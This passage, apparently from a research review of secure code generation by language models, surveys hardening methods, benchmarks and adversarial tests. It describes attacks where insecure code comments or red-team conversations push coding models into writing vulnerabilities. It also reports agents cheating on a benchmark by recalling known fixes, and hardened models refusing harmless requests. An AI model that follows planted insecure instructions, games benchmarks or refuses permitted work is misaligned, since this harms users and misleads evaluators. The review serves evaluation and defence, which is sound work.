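The most serious gap is that the audit reports no CodeSecEval results for undefended models, with or without attack. Neither its results nor its appendix includes CodeGen without SVEN, CodeLlama without SafeCoder or GPT-3.5 without PromSec. SVEN's 5.8% could be better or worse than CodeGen's score alone, so the audit cannot support its statement that security methods "systematically compromise functionality". Other experiments, such as Fu and colleagues' re-test of SVEN, provide much better evidence for that claim.

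The same gap affects the first phase, so the audit's results don't show whether reversed comments reduced SVEN's advantage over the unmodified CodeGen. If CodeGen would have stayed at its original 59% with reversed comments, SVEN lost 13 of its 35 points of advantage. If CodeGen would also have dropped by 13 points, SVEN kept all 35 points over a weaker baseline.

The audit's results are fair evidence that the published versions of these three methods are fragile. The models are also old, so the results are a poor guide to how a current model would behave.

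### How undefended models react to changed prompts

Models with no security training also change their answers when a prompt changes, even if the change is meaningless. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tried 18 random edits at each token of the CWEval prompts, replacing one letter, three letters or the whole token. They then ran CWEval's functional and security tests on the programs that CodeLlama-70B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote from the edited prompts.

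In one case, a stray letter in the task description made DeepSeek-Coder leave out a path traversal check when unpacking an archive. The model always took the most likely token, and repeating the unedited prompts changed the verdict in only 2 of 324 cases, so chance explains few of the verdict changes after edits. Edits did more harm than good overall, especially in the middle of a prompt, but at most positions only a few of the 18 edits mattered. Qwen3-Coder, the strongest of the three models, was also the least affected.

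These typos contain no instruction, so the model can't be switching between secure and insecure code because the prompt told it to. Its choice between the two can be close enough that almost any change to the prompt reverses it. A robustness test therefore needs a control with harmless edits of about the same size. Without one, an auditor may attribute an effect to the attack when a typo would have had the same effect.

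*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found more vulnerabilities when prompts were less clear and complete, and changes to structure and word order hardly altered that trend. This suggests that the audit's sparse and informal prompts may have worsened results partly because they left out information.

Explicit instructions have a much larger effect than typos. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten undefended open models on 700 unfinished web functions, each with a comment that asked for something insecure. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completed programs had a vulnerability of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 ordinary tasks. The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters, and neither the larger nor the newer ones were clearly safer. Instruction tuning lowered the rate in all three pairs of models that allowed a direct comparison, but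 by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the comments, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge. Every attacked task passed a visitor's input to a risky operation, while most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little chance to write a vulnerability. A fair test would use the same unfinished function twice and change only the comment. Still, a rate above 77% on every model leaves little doubt that undefended models usually follow such comments. SVEN and SafeCoder therefore look better in the audit's first phase than the audit suggests, since both kept a security rate of about 80% with similar comments. The tasks and detectors differ, so the two results are not directly comparable.

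### Is obeying an insecure comment a failure?

Suppose a comment above the image function says that checking the path is unnecessary. The model receives the same text whether the developer wrote the comment or copied it from a forum as part of a code snippet, without reading it closely. If the developer wrote it for a throwaway script on a private machine, the model is correct to leave out the check. The result is hardly a vulnerability by the usual definition, because the program does what its owner intended. If the comment came from the copied snippet, the same program gives a stranger control.

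Munir and colleagues therefore treat the problem as one of provenance, or who wrote each part of the context. In their view, a model may follow instructions from the developer but should treat instructions in outside material as information about that material. Current models receive everything as one stream of text, so they have no reliable way to make this distinction. The team's experiment does not make it either, because its standard prompt told every model to complete the parts that the comments marked, which gave the models permission to obey. The 77% to 92% range measures how often a model follows an insecure instruction that appears to come from its user. An attack through a planted comment could succeed more or less often.

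The audit is stricter and counts any loss of security as a broken guarantee. There is some reason for this, since a company that sells a hardened model can't see who wrote a comment, and code meant for a private test often ends up in use. But a model that never accepts a developer's decision to leave out a protection would be irritating and sometimes wrong.

When harmless rephrasing makes a hardened model write insecure code, its security training has failed, because nobody asked for the flaw. If a comment asks for the flaw, however, the drop in the security rate mainly measures how readily the model follows instructions. Whether following them was a mistake depends on information that neither the audit nor Munir and colleagues gave the model.

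A model can respond to an adversarial prompt by refusing, but then the user gets no code. Liu and colleagues show PurpCode declining to write a function that sends email because the request said to leave security aside. The function itself was harmless, and the model could have written it securely, with an encrypted connection, and explained the choice.

Another option is to check the finished program, which works no matter who wrote the comment. Munir and colleagues tried three kinds of check on the vulnerable programs. Bandit caught 21.4%, a tool that traces user input through the code caught 32.1%, and a small language model acting as judge caught 71.0%. Together they caught 78.4%. These figures are slightly too high because each check also helped decide which programs counted as vulnerable. Munir and colleagues recommend training models to give outside text less authority, and possibly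 marking that text in the prompt, but they did not test either idea.

### Tests of newer methods

Few hardening methods from 2025 and 2026 come with published tests of this kind. PurpCode is the main exception, and its test includes an undefended model for comparison, which the audit lacks. The audit left out HexaCoder and SecCoder, among others, either as minor variations or because the materials needed to reproduce them could not be obtained.

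The prompts came from the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which five university teams tried to make other teams' coding models misbehave. Each conversation could last up to five turns. Liu and colleagues gave several models 1,000 conversations that had been aimed at an earlier, 8-billion-parameter version of PurpCode. They checked the code with CodeGuru, an Amazon analyzer. The next table compares four versions of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

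| Version | Security rate on the attack conversations |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 47.9% |
| ProSec | 58.0% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% |
| PurpCode | 79.3% |

All three methods kept some advantage under attack, and PurpCode led by 31 points even though the attackers had tailored the conversations to it. Training on about 11,000 adversarial versions of coding prompts probably helped. A 32-billion-parameter PurpCode reached 77.6%, compared with 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53.6% for o4-mini, two leading models of mid-2025, since replaced.

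However, these rates measure only security, so they have the same weakness as the audit's first phase. CodeGuru also supplied PurpCode's reward during training, and nobody ran the programs. An analyzer has nothing to flag in an answer without code, which matters most for SafeCoder because this version often refused harmless requests. Blanket refusal is a less likely explanation for PurpCode's result. Some refusals may have been the right answer in these conversations. The experiment still can't show how often a user under attack would get a program that is both secure and correct.

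Automated tools could make such tests easier to run. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a system of agents that searches for prompts on which a coding assistant fails. The system found 11% to 66% more problems than earlier techniques, and its test cases made safety training 17% more effective.

No published study appears to compare the base and hardened models under adversarial prompts with both functional and security tests for the steering methods, SecPI and SecureVibe. Tessa and colleagues called for this combination in June 2026. SecPI would be an especially interesting case because the model reasons about security before writing code. That reasoning might lead it to reject an insecure comment, but the comment could also influence the reasoning itself.

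## Independent comparisons at equal cost

Dai and colleagues tested the same models with and without a security method, which the January 2026 audit did not do. The three researchers had developed none of the methods. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec to small open models, and also applied PromSec to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

### Four methods on more than 2,000 tasks

The tasks came from BigCodeBench and from SecCodePLT, a set of 1,201 security-related Python tasks. SecCodePLT had no usable unit tests, so the team had a Qwen model propose inputs and ran the reference solutions on them to get the expected outputs. A program counted as secure only if it passed CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer.

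Little of the claimed gain remained in independent comparisons. On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec mostly lowered the share of programs that were both secure and correct, and PromSec more than halved it on two models. Constrained decoding raised that share on CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered it on DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. The test also favored constrained decoding, because the team chose its constraints from flaws that the analyzers had found in the unmodified model's code, then used the same analyzers to score the result.

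PromSec did not help larger models either. It lowered GPT-3.5's secure-and-correct rate from 32.2% to 24.5% and GPT-4o's from 37.7% to 35.6%. The SecCodePLT results are less informative because even GPT-4o solved only 8.7% of those tasks, so there was little working code to break.

The methods also broke programs that needed no repair. Without a security method, DeepSeek-Coder wrote 146 working programs with a detected flaw and 222 without one. SVEN turned 69 of the 146 into programs that were labelled secure but failed their tests, and it broke 132 of the 222 (59%). Some of the 222 would probably have failed on a second run without SVEN, but a loss that large is hard to explain by chance.

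Occasionally a method added a vulnerability. When asked to copy data from one spreadsheet to another, Qwen2.5-Coder read and saved the file with a Python library. With constrained decoding, it instead built a shell command from the two filenames, which allows command injection.

*Poster* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), a summary of the same study, reports that many methods degrade the base model by more than 50%. That figure fits the worst cases, such as PromSec on two models, better than the typical case. The study also did not give the methods equal compute. PromSec can call a model many times per task, while SVEN calls it once, so even a gain from PromSec would not have shown that it was the better use of those calls.

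### What 628 studies measured

Kadam (2026) considers cost in *Beyond Passing Tests*, which combines a review of 628 studies with new experiments on techniques meant to make generated code more secure, efficient or readable.

Of the 628 studies, 182 targeted security. Only 70 of all the studies measured security, speed or readability in addition to the quality they targeted, so the effect of most security methods on speed or readability is unknown. Many more studies, 526, measured correctness in some form. But of 561 results that reported an improvement in the targeted quality, 161 did not include a measure of correctness.

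These counts are approximate. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted the data and Kadam reviewed it, but a second reader disagreed with about one in five of the recorded directions of effect. In one experiment, RefleXGen, a method in which the model revises its own code, lowered a model's pass rate from 86.7% to 69.8%. In another, GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure C and Java programs to improve them, and critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6% after five rounds.

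Few studies gave their baseline as many model calls as their method. FDSP, for example, tries several candidate fixes per program, and Kadam concludes that much of its gain comes from sampling.

### Best-of-n as the baseline

In the new experiments, every technique had the same maximum number of model calls per task, including calls to a critic or reviewer. The baseline was best-of-n, which uses all its calls for independent drafts. Its ranker discards drafts that fail the example tests in the prompt, then picks the remaining draft with the lowest weighted count of alerts from the analysis tools Bandit, Safety and Pylint (a code-style checker).

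Techniques that need only one call, such as a longer prompt, used their remaining calls the same way. With four calls, the test of a security instruction therefore consists of four drafts written with the instruction and ranked by the same rule. Comparing this with plain best-of-4 isolates the instruction's effect.

If each draft has a chance p of being secure and correct, the chance that at least one of n drafts is good is

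1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draft independently has a 45% chance of being good, at least one of four will be good 91% of the time. A ranker that always picked a good draft when there was one would therefore score 91%, while one that chose at random would score 45%. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 45.0% on CWEval with one call and 48.1% with best-of-4. Its true ceiling is below 91% because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the small gain suggests that the ranker often misses a good draft when there is one.

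More drafts don't always help such a ranker. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.9%, 78.2%, 74.4% and 86.3% on CWEval with 1, 4, 8 and 16 drafts. Gemma 4 31B's rate fell beyond four drafts. The best-of-n reference is simple and takes little compute, but it is far from the best possible use of several drafts.

### Security results by family

The main experiment tests ten techniques, including best-of-n, on four models. The table gives the secure-and-correct rate on CWEval in percent, with the BaxBench rate in brackets. Every row except the first allows four calls.

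| Technique | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 74.9 (58.5) | 45.0 (26.4) | 49.5 (33.0) | 47.3 (30.2) |
| Best-of-4 | 78.2 (60.5) | 48.1 (34.0) | 55.4 (40.1) | 50.4 (37.1) |
| Prompting: instruction naming the quality | 66.9 (55.1) | 46.1 (28.6) | 58.9 (36.1) | 50.0 (33.6) |
| Prompting: plan first | 74.3 (54.7) | 46.7 (27.5) | 46.5 (35.0) | 45.4 (31.6) |
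| Analyzer loop | 79.9 (61.5) | 53.1 (30.5) | 56.3 (38.4) | 52.7 (36.3) |
| Self-refinement | 71.7 (59.5) | 47.2 (28.5) | 48.0 (35.0) | 46.9 (33.7) |
| Coder and reviewer | 73.2 (60.6) | 48.5 (28.3) | 48.7 (35.5) | 49.5 (33.5) |
| Retrieval | 74.8 (62.8) | 47.5 (31.4) | 50.4 (39.2) | 48.5 (35.0) |
| Training: fine-tuning with LoRA | – | – | 53.7 (36.7) | 55.8 (37.6) |
| Training: preferences | – | – | 54.8 (39.4) | 56.4 (35.9) |
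| Training: reinforcement learning | – | – | 56.2 (38.2) | 53.2 (38.5) |

No technique beat best-of-4 by more than the margin of error on either benchmark with any model, and several did clearly worse. Planning lowered the BaxBench rate on all four models, the quality instruction lowered it on three, and self-refinement and the reviewer each lowered it on two.

The margins of error are wide, at 5 to 9 points on CWEval and 4 to 5 on BaxBench, so "no better than best-of-4" means that the experiment found no difference, and it could easily have missed a gain of three or four points. Best-of-4 itself clearly beat a single call for the three open models on BaxBench, but not for any model on CWEval.

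The analyzer loop roughly matched best-of-4 with fewer calls. It scored 0.9 to 5.0 points higher on CWEval for all four models, but lower on BaxBench for three. The loop stops when it has nothing left to fix, and the iterative techniques used about 60% of their allowed calls on average.

Choosing a stronger model mattered more than choosing a technique. A single call to Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost 22 points higher on CWEval than gpt-oss-120b with its best technique. Kadam also tested nine other current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and on seven of them best-of-4 had a higher CWEval rate than prompting, planning, self-refinement, review and retrieval.

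The measured loss of correctness depended on the tasks. On HumanEval+, the analyzer loop scored 5 to 10 points lower in pass@1 than a single call on three models, even though the loop kept only revisions that passed the example tests. On programming contests held after all the models had finished training, no technique differed clearly from a single call. The models may have memorized HumanEval+ solutions that a revision then spoils, or scores near 96% may have had little room to rise. The contest results could have shown a ten-point loss but not a five-point one, and contest problems rarely involve security.

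### Sixty-six techniques on one model

Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, including SafeCoder, PurpCode and SecCoderX. They were chosen from techniques whose developers had reported a gain without a loss of correctness. Each ran as published, with up to 16 calls, so the number of calls was not strictly equal. Kadam compared them mainly with best-of-n at about four calls, and also compared each family of techniques with a reference that used close to that family's typical number of calls.

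Only one technique, CodeChain, beat the main reference on its primary measure by more than the margin of error. Another 22 fell below the reference by more than that margin, and the remaining 43 were within it. CodeChain is designed to make code more readable, so no security technique clearly won. With 66 comparisons, one or two wins would be expected by chance alone. Chance is much less likely to explain the 22 losses, but all 66 comparisons use the same reference runs, so a reference score that was high by chance would make many techniques look worse.

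The next table shows how many techniques in each family improved every measure of their target, ignoring margins of error. It covers all 66 techniques, of which 29 target security.

| Family | Typical calls per task | Better than a single call | Better than best-of-n at similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.9 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tool feedback | 4.9 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Self-refinement | 5.1 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
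| Several agents | 8.0 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Retrieval | 3.1 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Decoding | 3.8 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Training | 1.0 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Of the techniques tested, 51 beat a single call, which suggests that most of the original claims were correct, but the developers had used a baseline that was too weak. The last column does not compare the training family at equal cost, because most of its techniques made one call and were compared with best-of-2. A company that serves millions of requests may well prefer to pay for training once rather than for a second draft on every request.

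### Why fewer alerts seldom meant more secure, working code

Of the 29 security techniques, 23 triggered fewer alerts from CyberSecEval's rule-based detector than best-of-n did. Only 6 had a higher secure-and-correct rate than best-of-n on CWEval, even before allowing for the margin of error.

In the main experiment, the analyzer loop also reduced security alerts more than best-of-4 did, but its secure-and-correct rates on CWEval and BaxBench were close to those of best-of-4. On a set of Python security prompts, between 43% and 49% of programs had at least one security alert with a single call, compared with 31% to 38% with best-of-4 and 14% to 16% with the loop.

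This is partly because empty and broken programs trigger few alerts. A repair can also pass an analyzer's checks without being good. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed CodeQL.

The detector also misses many vulnerabilities. CyberSecEval's developers estimated that it catches 79% of insecure code, but when the CWEval team later ran it on CyberSecEval's own vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562 of 1,916 (29%). A method could remove every flaw the detector flagged and still leave 71% of the samples vulnerable. The CWEval team used extracted snippets, which may have made detection harder, so the true rate could lie between the two estimates.

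CyberSecEval and CWEval also prompt models with different tasks, so a technique might really improve security on one and not the other. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the detector and the security tests on the same programs. Lunghi and colleagues did this for their analyzer-guided methods and got a similar result.

### How much weight the re-evaluation can bear

Kadam is the paper's only author, and Kadam's coworkers checked its data and rated its code. This is a bigger concern for the readability ratings than for the security results, because CWEval and BaxBench use tests and exploits.

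A larger risk is that some techniques underperformed because of how Kadam ran them. Kadam adapted public code for 43 of the 66 techniques and rebuilt the other 23 from their papers. Of the 52 implementations Kadam could check against a published number, 48 came within 5% of it. The other 14 had no such number. Kadam also used the settings from the original papers without tuning them for Gemma 4 31B, and a technique designed for an older model might need different settings. Finally, results on one mid-sized model may not hold for stronger ones.

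The ranker's use of analyzers affects the readability and security comparisons differently. For the 15 techniques that target readability, the primary measure was Pylint's score, and best-of-n selected its programs partly by Pylint's alerts. This made best-of-n unusually hard to beat and may explain some of the 22 clear losses. For security, the primary measure was CWEval, which the ranker did not use. Analyzers predict CWEval results poorly, so best-of-n was easier to beat on security than it would be with a ranker that could identify secure code. SecCodePRM, a learned ranker trained on analyzer labels, has already done better on CWEval than ranking drafts by their probability.

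### Knowing a rule and applying it

An imperfect ranker is one reason a model that can write secure code often doesn't deliver it. Patir, Guo, Cai and Hu looked for another reason in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", June 2026), which is unrelated to the 2025 paper with the same short title. They asked whether models know the rules of secure coding and whether models follow them when writing programs.

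To measure knowledge of 456 published rules, the team turned them into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it, and whether it applies in a given situation. Four systems averaged between 86% and 97% on each of three rule collections. They did worst on questions about the dangers of breaking low-level rules for C and C++.

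The same systems then wrote one program for each task in CWEval and BaxBench. The table gives the secure-and-correct rate, with pass@1 in brackets, both in percent.

| Model and method | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.2 (68.9) | 3.8 (12.8) |
| Prompt asking for secure code | 42.9 (68.1) | 5.1 (12.2) |
| Critique and revise | 37.0 (48.7) | 7.4 (13.5) |
| SafeCoder | 40.3 (65.5) | 8.4 (17.1) |
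| PurpCode | 30.3 (51.3) | 4.6 (9.9) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 60.5 (84.9) | 34.2 (52.6) |
| Prompt asking for secure code | 72.3 (82.4) | 38.3 (53.8) |
| Critique and revise | 57.1 (59.7) | 30.6 (38.5) |
| Codex agent with files and a shell | 91.6 (96.6) | 41.8 (58.2) |

The paper's appendix lists SafeCoder's 8.4% on BaxBench as 4.8%, but only 8.4% is consistent with the other published rates. Neither SafeCoder nor PurpCode improved on CWEval, and neither scored meaningfully higher than the unmodified Qwen model on the knowledge questions.

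Averaged over these systems and methods, the knowledge score exceeded the secure-and-correct rate by 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. Patir and colleagues call this the knowledge-actuation gap. The gap is hard to interpret because guessing can earn about half the marks on yes-or-no questions but almost none on programming tasks. Much of it also comes from broken code rather than vulnerabilities. On BaxBench, 87% of the unmodified Qwen model's servers didn't work, and only 9% worked but were vulnerable. On CWEval, the figures were 31% and 28%, so it is a better measure of unused security knowledge.

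The individual failures support the idea more directly. In one task involving a web response header, SafeCoder's program followed the general rule to validate input but checked the wrong property. It tested only whether the visitor's text was valid UTF-8, a standard character encoding that includes the line breaks an attacker needs.

A model can also follow a sound security rule but violate the task's requirements. In a task that required a specific mode of AES encryption, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini revised its program to use a more secure mode. As a result, the program could no longer exchange data with code that expected the required mode.

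The team tested whether reminding a model of the relevant rule closes the gap. Adding the rule to the prompt raised the share of working programs that were secure by 12.4 points, averaged over both models and benchmarks. But fewer programs worked, and the share of all programs that were both secure and correct fell by 1.1 points. The Codex agent did far better without the reminder, perhaps because it could run its code and fix what failed. This comparison wasn't at equal cost, since the agent could take many steps while the plain model answered once.

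## Studies of current models and coding agents on realistic tasks

Most of the training experiments used small or older models, so they don't show how much of the problem remains in current systems. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published results for 32 models on CWEval's 119 single-function tasks. They sampled 100 programs per task from each model, 380,800 in all. The models come from Google, OpenAI and five developers of open-weight models, with three successive versions from each. None of the prompts asked for secure code.

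### How release date and size changed the gap

The team tracked the share of all programs that work but are vulnerable, calculated as pass@1 minus the secure-and-correct rate. The table shows how this share changed between each developer's first and newest large models in the study.

| Developer | First model | Newest model | Change in gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 |
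| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3 (235B) | Qwen 3.5 (397B) | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 | GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax M3 | −5.6 |

Every change except Google's is statistically significant. Among the newest large models, the gap ranges from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of Google's models' programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, but the share that were both secure and correct rose by about the same amount, so the gap barely changed. In all seven families, the newest large model wrote secure and correct code more often than the first.

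Progress was uneven. OpenAI's gap was narrowest with the middle version, GPT-5, and widened by three points with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some newer models also made mistakes that their predecessors avoided. In one task, a function searches a text for a pattern the caller supplies. The earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, but the newest ones treated the pattern as a regular expression, which lets an attacker send one that ties up the server.

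To test the effect of size, the team compared 11 smaller, cheaper models with their larger counterparts, once with a single attempt per task and once with fifty. The gap did not differ significantly in 13 of the 22 comparisons. The smaller model's gap was significantly wider in eight and narrower in one. With one attempt, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was 6.3 points wider than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap was 4.8 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Google released Flash six months after Pro, so its age may matter as much as its size.

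Almost every model, large or small, still writes code that lets attackers forge lines in a log and code that lets them add headers to a web response. Removing line breaks from the input fixes both flaws. Path traversal, the flaw in the image function, also remains common. On tasks that test for it, only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the newest models avoided it in more than half of their working programs. CWEval has only one or two tasks for several classes of flaw, so these results may partly reflect the particular tasks.

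The choice of library can matter more than the choice of model. When a task involved checking a cryptographic signature, 73% of the working Go programs were vulnerable but only 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. When the task was loading YAML data, 80% of the working Python programs were vulnerable, because the prompt imported an unsafe loader and most programs used it. The JavaScript loader is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs had the flaw.

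CWEval is older than most of these models, so its tasks may be in their training data. That could exaggerate the improvement, but it can't explain the flaws that remain. The study also omits Claude. In an earlier study of GPT, Claude and Llama, Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, and concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five open-weight families instead of one and found no such divide between open and closed models.

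### SusVibes: features that people once got wrong

A single function is a small part of what developers now ask for. In "vibe coding", a person describes a feature and accepts an agent's work with little review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark to test this on real Python projects. They looked for features that a human developer had first written with a vulnerability and later fixed, and turned each into a task in four steps:

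1. Go back to the version of the project before the fix and delete the vulnerable feature.
2. Have an AI agent write a feature request that describes what the deleted code did, without security guidance.
3. Use the project's existing tests as functional tests, and the tests that came with the fix as security tests.
4. Run the tests on three versions. Keep the task only if the version without the feature fails both sets, the vulnerable version fails only the security tests, and the fixed version passes everything.

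People then checked every security test and rewrote those that depended on details of the original fix. The 186 tasks cover 79 vulnerability classes. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change an average of 175 lines, compared with about 10 in CWEval.

One task asks for the function that Django, a web framework, uses to check passwords. The secure version does the slow password calculation even for accounts with no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that returns immediately for these accounts. Ordinary tests would not reveal the flaw, but an attacker who measures the delay can learn which usernames exist.

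That agent had the highest functional score in the original study. It produced correct code on 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure on 11.8%. The tasks overstate the everyday risk, as the 2021 Copilot scenarios did. They also can't show that agents do worse than people, because a human developer got every one of these features wrong the first time.

### Coding agents in 2026

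Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. It tells every agent to follow security best practices. It excludes tasks with unreasonably strict tests from the scores, and gives no credit when an agent has retrieved the known fix from the project's history, the web or its training data. The first three rows below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a snapshot from the first half of 2026. The last two rows come from separate runs that Compagna (2026) compared that September in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. The final column is the third column divided by the second.

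| Agent and model | Working | Secure and correct | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, agents became much better at writing working code, but the share of that code that was secure barely changed. That share was at least twice as high for the three later models, though Fable 5.1 still wrote working but vulnerable code on half of the tasks. In separate tests of frontier agents on SusVibes, Kadam found working but vulnerable code on about four tasks in ten.

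The ranking of the top models is less certain than the overall level of the scores. The percentages are consistent with 179 scored tasks, so Fable 5.1 finished nine tasks ahead of Opus 5, with one run each. If memorized solutions had counted, Opus 5 would have led by 46.4% to 41.3%. The review confirmed 38 cases of cheating by Opus 5 and 17 by Fable 5.1, and nearly all of Fable 5.1's cases were fixes recalled from training. Recalled fixes are harder to detect when a model writes them differently, so even the corrected scores may be too high.

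The scoring has also changed. Endor Labs first published a secure-and-correct rate of 7.8% for Cursor with Opus 4.6, and the later leaderboard gives 11.2%. A subsequent Endor Labs review found scoring errors and two more kinds of cheating.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, also affects the result. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29% for secure and correct code in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code. Frequent timeouts in Claude Code account for some of the difference.

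In one task, an agent had to make the error log of Home Assistant, a home automation system, available at a web address. The obvious way is to register the log as a static file, but static files in this project bypass the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. There was no hint of this in the request, and the agent could discover it only by reading code outside the feature. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves static files, noticed the bypass, and put the log behind the login. No other agent on the leaderboard solved the task.

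A coding agent that looks for the right flaw is more likely to produce secure code, but it doesn't always succeed. In their work on SecureVibe, Wang and colleagues labelled the steps that GPT-5.6 Sol took on SusVibes tasks where its code worked. Passing the security tests correlated with writing a defence against the relevant flaw (0.47), planning for that flaw (0.29) and testing for it (0.20).

On BaxBench, where models write complete web backends, the same team's GPT-5.6 Sol agent produced a working server for 57.9% of tasks, so its secure-and-correct rate is at most 57.9%. In Kadam's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 produced secure and correct code for 58.5% of tasks with a single call. The two set-ups differ too much to rank the models, but in both, at least four in ten tasks did not result in a secure, working application.

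### RealSec-bench: single functions in Java projects

To build *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on popular Java projects, picked 532 with many alerts, and collected more than 20,000 possible vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 and two security engineers removed false alarms, and the team kept only functions that the project's own tests exercise. That left 105 tasks from 30 projects. In each task, the model must write the function from a rewritten description that doesn't mention security.

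A program counts as secure if CodeQL raises no alert, or if a panel of language models judges the alert to be false. Of 89 alerts that people had reviewed, 44.9% were real. The panel kept 98% of the real alerts, and 81.7% of the alerts it kept were real. The panel can't catch flaws that CodeQL misses.

The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote working code for 16.2% of the tasks on the first attempt, and no model's secure-and-correct rate reached 6%. These models are older, and their low scores reflect missing context as much as weak security. In the basic test, the model saw the description and one worked example, but none of the surrounding project. Adding related code from the project helped the programs work but did little for security. The benchmark is also skewed toward log injection, which accounts for 56% of its tasks and is one of the two flaws that nearly every model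 in the longitudinal study still gets wrong.

### Reminders and vulnerability hints

Asking for secure code is not enough for agents on SusVibes, since all the agents scored above had received such a request. How much the request helped is unknown, because neither Endor Labs nor Zhao and colleagues published a comparison without it. Zhao and colleagues also tested two stronger prompts on the agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The first required the agent to start by picking relevant vulnerability classes from a list, and the second named the class that the task's security tests target. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks, out of 186.

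| Prompt | Working | Secure and correct | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 | 84 |
| Agent picks likely classes | 93 | 27 | 66 |
| Prompt names the class | 103 | 28 | 75 |

Letting the agent choose which vulnerability classes to consider gained five secure and correct solutions and lost 13 working ones. Naming the class for the agent worked better, with six gained and three lost, but 75 solutions remained vulnerable. An agent that knows what kind of flaw to avoid may still not know where in a large project it could occur. When the agent chose, it picked about seven classes per task, although the average task has one, and still missed a third of the relevant classes in the solutions that turned out secure. A gain of five or six tasks on one 2025 model is weak evidence for either prompt, though the loss of 13 working solutions is harder to dismiss.

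On RealSec-bench, adding a list of general security guidelines to the prompt raised the secure-and-correct rate of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 without reducing the number of working programs, but it cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working programs from 17 to 10. The paper reports that guidelines often led to code that didn't compile. On CWEval, a plain request for secure code worked well with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Because the effect varies by model, a developer has to test the prompt on each new model with both functional and security tests.

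### SecureForge: a system prompt written from failures

*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) collects the mistakes a model actually makes and uses them to write its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request. A person who writes a security prompt has to guess what those mistakes will be. The method needs only API access and has three stages.

First, a language model writes ordinary coding requests based on MITRE's examples for 25 common classes, and the method keeps those for which the target model's code triggers a Semgrep alert. Second, it rewords each request repeatedly to get more variety. If p(x) is the estimated chance that request x leads to flagged code, a reworded request x′ replaces x with probability

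min(1, p(x′) / p(x))

The search always accepts a rewording that fails more often. If a rewording lowers the chance of failure from 60% to 30%, the search accepts it half the time, which lets it move away from its starting point without drifting toward harmless requests. This stage produced 80,000 requests across the study.

Third, an optimizer called GEPA searches for system prompts that lead to fewer alerts. It runs the target model with a candidate prompt and gives GPT-5.4 the code, the alerts and the flagged lines. GPT-5.4 proposes a revised prompt, and GEPA builds on the prompts that lead to the fewest alerts.

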